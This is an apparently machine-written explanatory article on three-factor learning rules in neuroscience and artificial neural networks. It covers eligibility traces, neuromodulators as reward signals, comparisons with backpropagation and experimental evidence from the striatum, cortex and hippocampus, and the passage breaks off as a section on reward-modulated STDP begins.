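# Three-factor learning rules: neuromodulatory signals and credit assignment in artificial neural networks

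## The credit assignment problem and the three factors of a weight update

A three-factor learning rule changes the strength of a connection between two neurons based on the activity of the sending neuron, the activity of the receiving neuron, and a third signal that reaches many connections at once. In animals, the leading candidates for this third signal are neuromodulators, chemicals such as dopamine and acetylcholine that change the way many neurons respond or learn. In an artificial network, the signal is a number, such as the reward a robot has just received minus the expected reward. Neuroscientists developed these rules to explain how animals learn from success, failure and surprise. Engineers study them as an alternative to backpropagation, the standard algorithm for training artificial neural networks, especially for spiking networks, whose units communicate by brief all-or-nothing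 pulses.

### Credit across the network and across time

An artificial neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a number called a weight, adds up the results, and passes the sum through a simple function to produce its activity. A network consists of layers of these neurons, and each layer's activity is the input to the next. A loss function measures how bad the final output is, and learning means changing the weights to reduce this loss.

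The credit assignment problem is working out which weights to change, and in which direction. *Brain-Inspired Machine Intelligence* (Ororbia, 2023) defines credit assignment as giving credit or blame to the individual elements of a system according to their contribution to its final behaviour. The spatial side of the problem is that credit is hard to assign to a neuron near the input, because its effect on the output depends on every connection and neuron downstream of it.

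The temporal credit assignment problem arises when a system takes a series of actions before it receives feedback. A monkey that reaches for a morsel, picks it up and carries it to its mouth tastes food only at the end, when the neural activity behind the reach is over. Barto (1995), in *Adaptive Critics and the Basal Ganglia*, points out that such feedback generally evaluates the consequences of everything the system has done so far, without indicating which action earned it. A learning rule therefore needs some way to link an outcome to the earlier activity that caused it.

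### What backpropagation computes

A very small network illustrates how backpropagation handles the spatial problem. It has one input with the value 1, two hidden neurons (neurons between input and output), A and B, and one output neuron. Each hidden neuron receives the input through a weight of 0.5 and, to keep the arithmetic simple, passes on exactly what it receives, so both have an activity of 0.5. The weight to the output is +2 from A and −1 from B, so the output is 2 × 0.5 − 1 × 0.5 = 0.5. If the output should have been 1.5, the error, actual minus desired, is −1.

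Backpropagation sends this error backwards through the same weights. Neuron A gets −1 × 2 = −2 and neuron B gets −1 × −1 = +1. The update then subtracts the learning rate times the neuron's error times the input from each input weight. With a learning rate of 0.1, A's weight rises from 0.5 to 0.7 and B's falls from 0.5 to 0.4. If the output weights stay fixed, the new output is 1.4 − 0.4 = 1.0, so one step halves the error.

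A and B had the same input and the same activity, yet they needed opposite changes. The difference between them lay entirely in their outgoing weights. In a larger network the calculation repeats from layer to layer:

$$\delta_i = \phi'(h_i)\sum_k w_{ki}\,\delta_k, \qquad \Delta w_{ij} = -\eta\,\delta_i\,x_j$$

Here $\delta_i$ is the error of neuron $i$, $h_i$ its summed input, $\phi'$ the slope of its activation function, $w_{ki}$ the weight from neuron $i$ to neuron $k$ in the next layer, $x_j$ the activity of the sending neuron $j$, and $\eta$ the learning rate. Each neuron gets its own exact error. For networks with loops, programmers first unroll the network over its time steps and then apply the same procedure. This method, called backpropagation through time, also assigns credit across time.

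Few neuroscientists think that brains do this literally. The best-known objection is weight transport. To get −2 and +1, the algorithm had to use the forward weights +2 and −1 in reverse. A biological synapse carries signals one way, since the neurotransmitter comes from one side and the receptors sit on the other. Where the brain has feedback, it uses a separate set of synapses, which would have to keep matching the forward ones as learning changed both. Ororbia lists several further problems. Neurons would have to store their forward activity until the error came back. Something would have to time the alternation between forward and backward phases. No layer could change its weights until the signal had travelled to the output and back. The algorithm also needs the slope of every activation function, and an all-or-nothing spike does not have one.

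Some of these objections also matter for engineering. Backpropagation through time must store every neuron's state at every time step and process the steps in sequence. *Three-Factor Learning in Spiking Neural Networks* (Mazurek, Caputa and colleagues, 2025) lists the resulting memory use and slowness on long sequences among the main reasons to look for alternatives. These demands matter most on small devices that have to learn while they operate. But the same overview reports that backpropagation through time works very well on spiking networks once a smooth curve stands in for the missing slope of the spike, with results close to those of ordinary deep networks. Backpropagation therefore remains the standard for credit assignment that other rules have to meet, and the objections to it concern where it can run.

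### From Hebb's rule to a third factor

The oldest alternative uses only what is available at the connection itself. In 1949 the psychologist Donald Hebb proposed that a synapse grows stronger when the sending neuron repeatedly takes part in making the receiving neuron fire. In its simplest form the rule is

$$\Delta w_{ij} = \eta\,x_j\,y_i$$

where $x_j$ is the presynaptic activity (that of the sending neuron) and $y_i$ the postsynaptic activity (that of the receiving one). These are its two factors. Spike-timing-dependent plasticity, or STDP, is a version for spiking neurons: in the form most often studied, the connection strengthens if the presynaptic spike comes a few milliseconds before the postsynaptic one and weakens if the order is reversed.

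The simple rule is unstable on its own, because a stronger connection produces more joint activity, which strengthens it further. A decay term or an upper limit on the weights prevents this. A more serious problem is that the rule doesn't depend on whether a change was useful. *Neuromodulated Spike-Timing-Dependent Plasticity, and Theory of Three-Factor Learning Rules* (Frémaux and Gerstner, 2016) therefore classifies Hebbian learning as unsupervised. In the small network above, Hebb's rule would raise the input weights of A and B by the same amount, whatever the target was.

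Their example is an animal at the junction of a T-shaped maze. Neurons in its hippocampus represent the junction, and neurons elsewhere, perhaps in the striatum, represent the decision to turn left. Both groups are active together, so Hebb's rule strengthens the link between them whether or not there is food at the end of the left arm. If a success signal instead arrives when the animal finds food, and strengthens only the connections marked by recent joint activity, the link from "junction" to "turn left" grows. The link from "junction" to "turn right" does not, although the same chemical reaches it, because the neurons for turning right were silent. Joint activity therefore does some of the credit assignment before any reward arrives, by marking the connections that the success signal can strengthen.

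The mark on the connection is called an eligibility trace. Gerstner, Lehmann and colleagues (2018), in *Eligibility Traces and Plasticity on Behavioral Time Scales*, put the scheme into two equations that cover most of the rules in the field. One describes the trace $e_{ij}$:

$$\frac{de_{ij}}{dt} = \eta\,f(x_j)\,g(y_i) - \frac{e_{ij}}{\tau}$$

Joint activity builds the trace up, through some function $f$ of the presynaptic activity and some function $g$ of the state of the postsynaptic neuron. In the absence of joint activity the trace fades with a time constant $\tau$. So far the weight has not moved. It moves only through the other equation:

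$$\frac{dw_{ij}}{dt} = e_{ij}\,M(t)$$

$M$ is the third factor. If it is zero, the weight does not change, however large the trace is. A positive trace strengthens the connection if $M$ is positive and weakens it if $M$ is negative. $M$ can be negative even though a chemical concentration cannot, because it may stand for the deviation of a concentration from its running average, or for the difference between the concentrations of two chemicals with opposite effects.

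Suppose some joint activity has left a trace of 0.5 at time 0, $\tau$ is 2 seconds, and the two neurons then fall silent. After 1 second the trace has decayed to $0.5 \times e^{-1/2}$, or about 0.30. If a pulse with $M = +1$ arrives then and lasts 0.1 seconds, the weight grows by roughly 0.30 × 1 × 0.1 = 0.03. With $M = -1$ it shrinks by 0.03 instead. If the positive pulse had arrived after 4 seconds, the trace would have decayed to about 0.07 and the weight would have grown by only about 0.007.

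The choice of $\tau$ is a compromise. Gerstner and colleagues describe a baby who grasps for a bottle three times, about a second per attempt, and succeeds on the third. A trace much shorter than a second decays before the milk arrives, while a much longer one lets the milk reinforce the two failed movements almost as much as the successful one. Theorists therefore expected traces of about 0.2 to 2 seconds for learning simple actions. Experimenters have since measured traces, and their durations vary a good deal between brain regions. A decaying trace assigns temporal credit by recency alone, which is sensible but often gives the most credit to the wrong event.

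### One signal for all neurons, or one for each

The equation for the weight left open whether $M$ is the same everywhere. Gerstner and colleagues sort three-factor rules by this question.

In a Type 1 rule, $M$ is a single global number, and the weight changes by $e_{ij}\,M(t)$ as above. This fits the anatomy of the neurons that release neuromodulators, which branch across large regions of the brain, so a pulse reaches many synapses in parallel.

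A Type 2 rule starts from the same global number but lets each neuron respond to it in its own way:

$$\frac{dw_{ij}}{dt} = e_{ij}\,h_i\big(M(t)\big)$$

The function $h_i$ may be zero for neurons that the chemical does not reach, or it may multiply the signal by a fixed random number that differs from neuron to neuron. This type is not sharply distinct from Type 1. If a chemical reaches only half of a network, that half can be described as a Type 1 system inside a larger network with fixed weights.

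In a Type 3 rule each neuron $i$ has a third factor of its own:

$$\frac{dw_{ij}}{dt} = e_{ij}\,M_i(t)$$

The two hidden neurons from the earlier example, A and B, had the same input and the same activity, so their traces are equal. A Type 1 rule therefore changes both input weights by the same amount. Because A pushes the output up and B pulls it down, the two changes partly cancel at the output. If the output weights had been +2 and −2, the changes would have cancelled completely and the network would have learned nothing from that step. A Type 3 rule can deliver +2 to A and −1 to B, which are the signals that backpropagation supplied, with the sign reversed so that positive means "increase".

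Backpropagation is a Type 3 rule. The trace is the presynaptic activity times the slope of the neuron's activation function, and $M_i$ is the weighted sum of the errors in the next layer. Their product matches the backpropagation update term for term. The trace doesn't need to decay because the error follows immediately. Gerstner and colleagues make the same point, and add that computing this $M_i$ requires a well-tuned feedback circuit from the output to the earlier layers.

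The name "three-factor rule" therefore covers both a rule that broadcasts one number to a million neurons and an algorithm that calculates a million different numbers and delivers each to the right place. The rules differ in what the third factor contains and how it arrives. Barto made a related distinction between an evaluation, which scores how good the behaviour was, and an error vector, which also contains the direction in which each part of the output should change. A score is easy to broadcast, but it leaves spatial credit to be worked out by other means, such as randomness. If neurons vary their activity independently from trial to trial, their traces differ, and over many trials the changes that helped add up while the rest average out. How long this takes in a large network is one of the main issues in comparing scalar signals with neuron-specific ones. Some designs fall in between,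 such as feedback through fixed random weights in place of the exact ones.

Definitions of a three-factor rule vary. Mazurek and colleagues define it as any function of the two spike times and a modulatory signal, which may scale the weight change, reverse its sign, widen the time window for STDP or switch plasticity on and off. Gerstner and colleagues use a stricter definition and reserve the term for rules whose third factor carries information about the whole network's performance. They exclude a rule that multiplies presynaptic activity by two different measures of the postsynaptic voltage, since both measures describe the same neuron. By their definition, the same equation can be a three-factor rule when a target drives the neuron and a two-factor rule when no target is present. The stricter definition is more useful here because only a signal about performance can contribute to credit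 assignment.

### What the neuromodulators are thought to signal

If brains use a broadcast third factor, dopamine is the obvious candidate. Wolfram Schultz and others recorded dopamine neurons in monkeys and found that they fire in brief bursts in response to unexpected rewards and, after training, to stimuli that predict a reward. The neurons are usually thought to signal a reward prediction error, the reward received minus the reward expected. This signal can be positive or negative, as $M$ must be.

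In 2002 the neuroscientist Kenji Doya extended this reading to all four major neuromodulators by matching each with a quantity in reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. In his scheme, dopamine signaled the reward prediction error. Serotonin set the discount factor, which determines how much a distant reward counts compared with an immediate one. Noradrenaline controlled how consistently the animal picks the option that looks best rather than trying others. Acetylcholine set the learning rate.

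Only dopamine is a full third factor in this scheme. Acetylcholine would scale the weight changes without affecting their direction, serotonin would alter what counts as a good outcome, and noradrenaline would affect choices directly and learning only indirectly.

The proposal has held up unevenly. The dopamine part, which predates the proposal, has the most evidence. For serotonin, OIST's *Chapter 9. Meta-Learning*, a course text, cites recordings in which rats' serotonin neurons fired more while the animals waited for food or water, and later work from more than one laboratory in which activating these neurons with light promoted behaviour aimed at delayed rewards. But other experiments link the same neurons to flexible switching when the better option changes, and in 2021 Grossman and colleagues linked serotonin to adjusting the learning rate, the role Doya had assigned to acetylcholine.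 Noradrenaline seems to have different effects on different time scales. Researchers have linked short bursts to settling on the best response and a raised background level to exploration. Acetylcholine does help animals learn from new sensory input. A rival theory by Angela Yu and Peter Dayan, from 2005, gives it a somewhat different role, in which it signals uncertainty the animal already expects and noradrenaline signals unexpected uncertainty.

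Frémaux and Gerstner doubt that each neuromodulator has a single meaning. The time course of dopamine could carry a mixture of reward and novelty, acetylcholine could carry a different mixture, and different types of synapses could read out different combinations. Slow and fast changes in the level of one chemical might also mean different things. This leaves a fair amount of freedom in designing artificial networks, because the biological evidence for broadcast signals that affect plasticity is much firmer than the evidence for any particular list of what those signals represent.

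### From Crow and Klopf to "three factors"

The idea that experience leaves a fading trace is older than these equations. Ivan Pavlov argued in 1927 that a stimulus must leave a trace in the nervous system for an animal to connect it with an event that comes after the stimulus has ended. The psychologist Clark Hull later supposed that the traces of actions decay exponentially and are effectively gone after 30 to 40 seconds.

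Gerstner and colleagues trace three-factor rules to a 1968 proposal by Crow, who suggested that a wave of neural activity briefly changes the cells that took part, and that a reward signal arriving before the change fades strengthens the connections between those cells. Crow located this change in whole neurons. In 1972 A. Harry Klopf, a physiologist working for the US Air Force, moved it to the synapse and called it eligibility. In his theory of the "hedonistic neuron", every synapse that has helped to make a neuron fire becomes eligible for change. Eligible synapses strengthen if reward follows within a suitable period and weaken if punishment does. Klopf wanted to avoid any central source of training information, so his theory has no broadcast signal. Instead, reward and punishment reach a neuron through the same synapses that excite and inhibit it.

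In the late 1970s a group at the University of Massachusetts set out to assess Klopf's hypothesis. Andrew Barto joined as a postdoctoral researcher and Richard Sutton as a graduate student. In 1983 they and Charles Anderson published a network of neuron-like units that learned to balance a pole. According to Gerstner and colleagues, Barto was the first to speak of "three factors". By the early 1990s the link to neuromodulators was explicit. In *Using Aperiodic Reinforcement for Directed Self-Organization During Development*, Montague, Dayan and colleagues made Hebbian learning conditional on a wrong prediction of reinforcement and interpreted the signal as the delivery of a neuromodulator.

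Barto's 1995 chapter distinguishes two-factor from three-factor rules in a network with two parts, a "critic" that learns to predict future reward and an "actor" that chooses what to do. Both receive the same modulatory signal, the temporal-difference error, which is a reward prediction error that also counts the change in predicted future reward. In the critic, presynaptic activity alone makes a synapse eligible for change. Barto calls this a two-factor rule, counting presynaptic activity and the modulatory signal, whereas the two factors in Hebb's rule are presynaptic and postsynaptic activity. The actor's rule has three factors, because a synapse becomes eligible only if its input was active and its own unit selected the action. The temporal-difference error helps assign credit over time, since the critic's predictions supply feedback long before the reward arrives. But the error is the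 same for every unit, so credit is assigned across the network by competition between the actor units, in which only the winning unit learns.

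## What experiments in brains show about traces and teaching signals

The designer of Barto's network supplied its temporal-difference error. For a brain to learn by the same kind of rule, a signal with similar content would have to reach its synapses, and the synapses would need traces that last until it arrives. Neuroscientists have found evidence for both the signal and the traces. They have also found a form of plasticity that fits the standard equations poorly, and signals that differ between neighbouring neurons.

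### Dopamine as a reward prediction error

The case for dopamine as a teaching signal rests on Schultz's recordings in monkeys. Dopamine neurons first fired in a burst when a drop of juice arrived unexpectedly. Once a cue had come to predict the juice, they fired at the cue instead and hardly responded to the juice. If the juice then failed to arrive, firing fell below its usual rate at about the time the juice was due. Nothing happened in the monkey's surroundings at that moment, so the dip must reflect an expectation of both the juice and its timing.

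If the juice counts as 1, the three responses match reward minus expected reward: 1 − 0 = 1, 1 − 1 = 0 and 0 − 1 = −1. The temporal-difference error also accounts for the burst at the cue, because the cue raises the predicted future reward. *Signaling models for dopamine-dependent temporal contiguity in striatal synaptic plasticity* (Urakubo, Yagishita and colleagues, 2020) gives durations of 0.3 to 1 second for the bursts and 0.4 to 2 seconds for the dips.

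The main challenge to the prediction-error account came in 2022 from Huijeong Jeong, Vijay Namboodiri and colleagues, in *Mesolimbic Dopamine Release Conveys Causal Associations*. They proposed that animals learn by looking back from an important event to whatever preceded it more often than expected by chance, rather than by predicting forward from a cue to a reward. If a bell rang before 90 percent of meals but before only 10 percent of randomly chosen moments, it is a likely cause of meals. On this account, dopamine signals that an event's causes are worth learning. In one test, mice received drops of sugar water at unpredictable times. Their dopamine response to the drops grew with experience, as expected under the retrospective account. If dopamine carried a prediction error, the response should have stayed level, or shrunk as the mice came to expect drops in that setting.

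In 2025, Lechen Qian, Naoshige Uchida and colleagues replied with a different test. Mice learned that an odour predicted a reward, and then received additional rewards between trials. The dopamine response to this odour fell when the extra rewards came without warning, but stayed the same when a second odour preceded them. The retrospective model did not explain this difference, but a temporal-difference model did, provided that it represented the waiting time between trials in a suitable way. Because temporal-difference theory leaves the choice of representation to the modeller, the prediction-error account is flexible but also harder to refute.

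The dispute is over what $M$ contains. In both accounts, dopamine carries no information about which synapse contributed to the outcome. Dopamine neurons also don't all carry the same signal. The striatum is a deep brain region involved in choosing actions, and Gerstner and colleagues cite evidence that dopamine inputs to its ventral part respond to reward, while those to its tail respond to novelty. Using a single number for the whole brain is therefore a simplification, even for dopamine alone.

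### A trace of about two seconds in the striatum

Theorists had estimated the length of the eligibility trace from the duration of simple actions. Measuring it requires control over activity in the sending neuron, activity in the receiving neuron, and the arrival of the neuromodulator. Most early experiments bathed a slice of brain tissue in the neuromodulator throughout, so they could show that it mattered but not whether it could work if it arrived after the neurons' activity.

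*A critical time window for dopamine actions on the structural plasticity of dendritic spines* (2014) followed an earlier demonstration in locusts. In it, Sho Yagishita and colleagues controlled all three events in the mouse striatum. They worked on single spines, the tiny bulges on a neuron's branches where most excitatory synapses sit. A flash of light released the neurotransmitter glutamate at one spine to imitate a presynaptic spike, and an injected current then made the neuron fire three times. They repeated this pairing ten times in one second. A separate light stimulated the dopamine fibres with ten pulses over 0.3 seconds. After 15 trials, they measured the spine's volume, which increases with the strength of the synapse.

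Pairing without dopamine had no lasting effect. Dopamine enlarged the spine most when it began 0.6 seconds after the pairing started, while the pairing was still under way. It had a smaller effect when it began 1 second after the pairing ended, and no effect when it began 4 seconds after the end or came before the pairing.

Urakubo and colleagues, who include Yagishita, later offered a molecular explanation. An enzyme called adenylate cyclase type 1 becomes active only when calcium, which enters the spine during the pairing, reaches it together with a protein that dopamine releases inside the cell. In their model, the calcium signal acts after a lag of about 0.3 seconds and then fades with a time constant of about 2 seconds, while the dopamine signal is brief. The enzyme in effect multiplies the two signals, just as the theory multiplies the trace by the third factor. A drug that blocks the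 enzyme also blocked the next step of the chain in the spines. The match between the model's time window and the measured one is weaker evidence, because the modellers chose the lag and the time constant, and the cause of the lag is unknown.

The lag departs from the simple trace equation, in which an immediate signal has the most effect. In the striatum, dopamine that arrives at the same moment as the activity does little. Shindou, Shindou and colleagues (2018) found the same with a different method in *A silent eligibility trace enables dopamine-dependent synaptic plasticity for reinforcement learning*. They stimulated fibres from the cortex, made the receiving neuron fire three spikes 10 milliseconds later, and repeated this pairing 60 times at 10-second intervals. A flash of ultraviolet light released dopamine either 2 seconds before each pairing, at the same time, or 2 or 4 seconds after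 it.

Without dopamine, this pairing weakened the synapses by about 32 percent in neurons with the D1 type of dopamine receptor. Dopamine at 2 seconds cancelled the weakening, but dopamine at the other three times made no difference. The experimenters then blocked the weakening with a drug to test whether it was masking another effect. Dopamine at 2 seconds now strengthened the synapses by about 27 percent, and dopamine at the other times still caused no significant change. The trace is therefore not just another form of the weakening, since it remained when the weakening was blocked.

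The samples are small, with four to seven neurons for each dopamine delay in the experiment with the drug. The statistics for that experiment's key comparison are also inconsistent, because the published test statistic corresponds to a p-value of about 0.05, not the stated 0.009. The comparison without the drug is more reliable.

Shindou and colleagues argue that they were the first to show a silent trace in the striatum, because Yagishita's dopamine came during the pairing and not after it. That is true of Yagishita's strongest condition, but dopamine also had a weaker effect when it came one second after the pairing stopped. The two experiments therefore agree more than Shindou and colleagues suggest. In both, the trace ended sometime before 4 seconds.

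Shindou and colleagues also measured dopamine while repeating the stimulation that two other laboratories had used to study spike-timing-dependent plasticity. In both cases, the electrical pulses released dopamine. Experiments that seemed to test a two-factor rule had therefore included an uncontrolled third factor, which may be one reason laboratories had reported opposite effects for the same order of spikes.

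### Separate traces for strengthening and weakening in the cortex

In the field's equations, one trace can lead to a stronger or a weaker connection, depending on the sign of $M$. The cortex seems to use separate traces for strengthening and weakening. He, Huertas and colleagues (2015), in *Distinct Eligibility Traces for LTP and LTD in Cortical Synapses*, recorded from neurons in slices of mouse visual and prefrontal cortex and stimulated two separate sets of input fibres to each neuron. Input from one set came 10 milliseconds before a burst of spikes in the receiving neuron, the order that normally favours strengthening, and input from the other came 10 milliseconds after the burst. After 200 such pairings in 20 seconds, they puffed a neuromodulator onto the tissue from a pipette for 10 seconds.

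Under these conditions, pairing alone changed neither set. Noradrenaline strengthened only the inputs that had come before the burst, and serotonin weakened only those that had come after it. Neither chemical had a lasting effect on unpaired inputs. Both sets of inputs ended on the same neuron and received the same puff, so the difference between them must have been stored at the synapses. This is direct evidence that a broadcast chemical can change specific synapses, with the trace determining which ones change.

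The two traces also differ in duration. When noradrenaline came 5 seconds after the pairing, the strengthening was about half as large, and at 10 seconds it was gone. Serotonin still worked after 2.5 seconds but not after 5. To mimic natural conditions more closely, He and colleagues used light to make the tissue release its own noradrenaline or serotonin for 1 second after each of 40 pairings, 20 seconds apart. This also worked, but control inputs paired 10 seconds out of step with the light did not change. Release before the pairing had no effect. A later paper, *Norepinephrine potentiates and serotonin depresses visual cortical responses by transforming eligibility traces*, extends the result from synapses in slices to the responses of the visual cortex.

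Dopamine had no effect in the visual cortex, which has few dopamine fibres. In the prefrontal cortex, which has many, it strengthened the same inputs that noradrenaline did. A drug that mimics acetylcholine had no effect in either region when given after the pairing. So no single chemical acts as the third factor throughout the cortex. Converting the trace also depended on receptors being anchored close to the synapse. When the experimenters loosened the anchoring of the relevant noradrenaline or serotonin receptor, the chemical could no longer convert the trace, although ordinary plasticity still worked.

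Two traces of different length can serve some of the functions that theorists usually assign to the reward prediction error. He et al. built a model network whose neurons stay active for a while after a stimulus, and for longer as the connections among them strengthen. When the reward arrives, each connection changes by its strengthening trace minus its weakening trace. If activity ended well before the reward, mostly the longer-lasting strengthening trace remains, so the connections grow stronger and the activity lasts longer the next time. As the activity extends towards the reward, the weakening trace has less time to fade. Because the weakening trace can reach a higher maximum, it eventually equals the strengthening trace and learning stops. The network has then learned when the reward is due, although the third factor signalled only that a reward had arrived, without subtracting the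 expected reward.

### Dopamine after minutes in the hippocampus

In the hippocampus, a region involved in memory and navigation, the delays are much longer and the interpretation is less certain. Brzosko, Schultz and Paulsen, in *Retroactive modulation of spike timing-dependent plasticity by dopamine* (2015), paired single presynaptic and postsynaptic spikes 100 times over about 8 minutes. Synapses strengthened when the presynaptic spike came 10 milliseconds before the postsynaptic one, and weakened when it came 20 milliseconds after. If dopamine was present during the pairing, synapses strengthened even when the presynaptic spike came second.

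Dopamine could also reverse the weakening afterwards. Synapses ended up stronger than they had started when the experimenters added dopamine up to about a minute after the weakening protocol ended, but the weakening remained if they waited 10 minutes or more. In 2017 Brzosko and colleagues added acetylcholine and found that even the order that normally strengthens synapses then weakened them. Dopamine within a minute again turned this into strengthening. They also simulated an animal searching for a reward, in which acetylcholine during exploration weakened the connections that had been active and dopamine at the reward strengthened the ones that had led there. When the reward moved, acetylcholine helped the animal give up the old location quickly.

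It is doubtful that this is an eligibility trace as the theory defines it. The dopamine stayed in the bath for about 10 minutes, so only its start had a definite time. The reversal also required weak stimulation of the synapses to continue while dopamine was present, and Shindou and colleagues argue that a true trace would need no further activity. Gerstner and colleagues suggest that the process may belong to memory consolidation, in which a synapse keeps a tag for about an hour and a neuromodulator makes a recent change permanent. The 2017 simulation used a trace of 2 seconds, not minutes. The striatal and cortical experiments are more relevant to linking an action to a reward a few seconds later.

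### Behavioural-timescale plasticity

Another finding in the hippocampus calls into question whether traces require activity on both sides of the synapse, as those described so far do. Many hippocampal neurons are place cells, which fire when the animal is in a particular location. In 2017 Katie Bittner, Jeffrey Magee and colleagues reported that a place cell in the area called CA1 can acquire its location in a single pass. The trigger is a plateau potential, a calcium-driven rise in the voltage of the cell's dendrites (its input branches) that lasts much longer than a spike. When the experimenters caused a plateau while a mouse ran along a track, the cell afterwards fired around where the plateau had occurred.

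In slices, researchers stimulated the inputs to a CA1 neuron with ten pulses, too weakly to make it fire, and produced a plateau potential in the neuron before or after the pulses. Inputs that had been active a second or two before or after the plateau became stronger. Five pairings potentiated them by about 200 percent, whereas the experiments in striatum and cortex needed dozens or hundreds of pairings. A mouse running at normal speed covers about 50 centimetres of track in a few seconds, so the cell begins to respond well before the animal reaches the place where the plateau occurred.

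A gap of seconds is too long for the input to have helped cause the plateau, so Bittner and colleagues called the process non-Hebbian. Gerstner and colleagues disagreed. Ten pulses on many fibres had raised the neuron's voltage by about 10 millivolts, and they argued that this rise could be the postsynaptic factor. Joint activity would then set a trace as usual, with the plateau as the third factor. They proposed testing this by controlling the postsynaptic voltage during the input, or by stimulating so few fibres that the voltage hardly moves. On their view, if only one synapse is active and the voltage rises by less than 2 millivolts, that synapse should acquire no trace.

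In 2021, Aaron Milstein, Magee and colleagues tested the role of voltage by causing plateaus in cells that already had a preferred location. Inputs active near the plateau became stronger, those that supported the old location became weaker, and the cell's preferred location moved. Two explanations fitted these results. The direction of change could depend on how active the receiving neuron is when the input arrives, as in a conventional rule, or on how strong the synapse already is. The two are hard to separate because the receiving neuron is most active where its inputs are strong. Milstein and colleagues separated them by artificially changing the neuron's activity while its synapses stayed as they were. The results followed synaptic strength and not activity, so they argue that a rule requiring simultaneous presynaptic and postsynaptic activity does not fit. These results do not address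 the prediction about a single active synapse.

Cone and Shouval (2021), in *Behavioral Time Scale Plasticity of Place Fields*, turned this into a compact rule:

$$\frac{dW}{dt} = (1-W)\,T^{p}P - W\,T^{d}P$$

$W$ is the strength of the synapse on a scale from 0 to 1. $T^{p}$ and $T^{d}$ are traces for strengthening and weakening that depend only on presynaptic activity. $P$ is the instructive signal that the plateau triggers, and it is the same at all of the neuron's synapses. The weaker a synapse is, the more it can strengthen and the less it can weaken.

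Over repeated laps, the weight settles at the value where the two terms cancel, $I^{p}/(I^{p}+I^{d})$, where each $I$ is the overlap of a trace with the instructive signal over a lap. If an input active close to the plateau has $I^{p}=3$ and $I^{d}=1$, its weight tends to 0.75. If an input farther away has $I^{p}=0.2$ and $I^{d}=0.8$, its weight tends to 0.2. A synapse that starts at 0.5 therefore strengthens in the first case and weakens in the second, although the rule and the plateau are the same. Because the traces last for a fixed time rather than a fixed distance, the model also predicts wider place fields when the animal runs faster.

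Cone and Shouval call this a two-factor rule, with presynaptic activity and the instructive signal as the factors. Barto's critic had the same structure. The important difference is that Barto's signal was common to all units, whereas a plateau occurs in one neuron. Gerstner and colleagues suggest two possible explanations for the plateaus. A global signal of surprise or novelty might make all CA1 neurons ready for a plateau, which then occurs by chance in some of them. Alternatively, each neuron might receive its own component of an error signal. Only the second would improve spatial credit assignment beyond what the traces and chance provide. The hippocampal experiments do not show which explanation is right, because nobody knows what each place cell should have done.

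### Opposite signals to neighbouring neurons

Francioni, Tang and colleagues (2025) solved that problem in *Vectorized instructive signals in cortical dendrites during a brain-computer interface task* by deciding themselves what each neuron should do. The study appeared in *Nature* in February 2026, according to MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences, but the numbers below come from the January 2025 preprint.

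The team chose eight or ten intermingled neurons in the retrosplenial cortex, a region near the back of the brain, and split them at random into two equal groups, P+ and P−. A microscope tracked their activity through a fluorescent calcium indicator, and a computer subtracted the average activity of P− from that of P+. The difference set the angle of a striped pattern on a screen in front of the mouse. P+ activity turned the pattern towards the target angle, and P− activity turned it away. A mouse that reached the target within 28 seconds received a drop of sugar water. The experimenters set the threshold so that untrained activity would succeed about half the time. Raising the activity of all the neurons at once did not help, because the task depended on the difference between the groups.

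Six mice trained for 14 days and improved. P+ neurons stayed as active as before, while P− neurons became less active. Throughout training, Francioni and colleagues recorded each neuron near the cell body and farther up in its apical dendrite, the long branch that reaches towards the brain's surface. Theorists had proposed that feedback arrives in the apical dendrite, separately from the ordinary input near the cell body. Because the two sites are usually active together, the researchers measured whether the dendritic signal was larger or smaller than expected from the signal at the cell body.

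The dendritic signal differed between P+ and P− neurons, whereas a single broadcast error should affect both groups in the same way. While the error was shrinking, the signal was larger in P+ neurons than in P− neurons (averages of 0.005 and −0.14 in standardised units). While the error was growing, the order reversed (−0.10 and 0.05). The statistical tests treat 240 to 292 measurements per group as separate neurons, but six mice with at most five neurons per group in each mouse provide no more than 30 per group, so the tests must count the same neurons many times. The better evidence is that the pattern appeared in all six mice.

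The error shrinks when P+ neurons are more active or P− neurons are less active, which could have produced the pattern without any teaching signal. To address this, Francioni and colleagues used a measure that is by construction uncorrelated with the size of the signal at the cell body. The pattern also remained when they used only neurons whose cell bodies were equally active in both conditions. The random split counts against a version of the broadcast theory in which each neuron has its own fixed response to a common signal, because fixed responses would not be expected to match roles that the experimenters had just assigned.

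To test whether the mice needed these dendritic signals to learn, the team used light to activate a type of inhibitory neuron that acts on apical dendrites. The difference between P+ and P− disappeared, and so did learning. On days 9 to 14, mice with the light on succeeded in 56 percent of trials, close to chance, compared with 80 percent for the other mice. They earned 1.9 rewards per minute, while the other mice earned 3.8.

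Besides affecting the dendrites, this intervention cut the rate of events at the cell bodies to about a fifth of normal. The team compensated by setting the threshold from activity recorded with the light on, so in principle the task was no harder. But neurons that have lost most of their activity might fail to learn for other reasons. The light was also on throughout the task, so the experiment can't fully separate learning from performance.

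The recordings suggest that these cortical neurons receive more feedback than a single number. *Reinforcement Learning Recruits Somata and Apical Dendrites across Layers of Primary Sensory Cortex* (2019), an earlier study, also suggests this. In mice that had learned to detect a pole, unexpected water rewards activated dendrites in the sensory cortex. The same kind of reward had not activated them while the mice were performing a lever-pressing task, although it should have if the dendrites received a global reward signal.

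It is much less clear how closely the signals resemble backpropagation. Francioni and colleagues tested whether two groups of neurons received signals of opposite sign, not whether each neuron received a signal proportional to its effect. The dendrites also tracked how fast the error was changing, whereas backpropagation sends the error itself. Nearby neurons that did not control the screen showed the P+ or P− pattern if their activity was correlated with that group's, so the feedback may be specific to groups of similar neurons rather than single cells. No one has yet shown that the dendritic signals change synapses rather than help the mouse control the pattern from moment to moment.

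It is also unclear where these signals come from. Francioni and colleagues list input from higher cortical areas, local circuits and neuromodulators as possible sources. Dopamine is one candidate because earlier experiments found that it contributes to learning in tasks of this kind. A global signal could therefore still determine when or how much synapses change, while the signals in the dendrites set the direction of change according to each neuron's role.

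## Reward-modulated plasticity in spiking networks

Reward-modulated spike-timing-dependent plasticity (STDP) is the simplest way to build an eligibility trace and a broadcast reward signal into a network of spiking neurons. It keeps the ordinary STDP rule, but a synaptic change takes effect only if a reward signal follows. Several theorists published versions of the rule in 2007, predicting the delayed effect of dopamine seven years before Yagishita and colleagues measured its time window in the striatum.

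### From a spike pair to a weight change

Each pair of spikes first adds to the eligibility trace $e$ the amount by which ordinary STDP would have changed the weight. In 2010, Frémaux, Sprekeler and Gerstner, in *Functional Requirements for Reward-Modulated Spike-Timing-Dependent Plasticity*, used these amounts for two spikes separated by a gap $\Delta t$:

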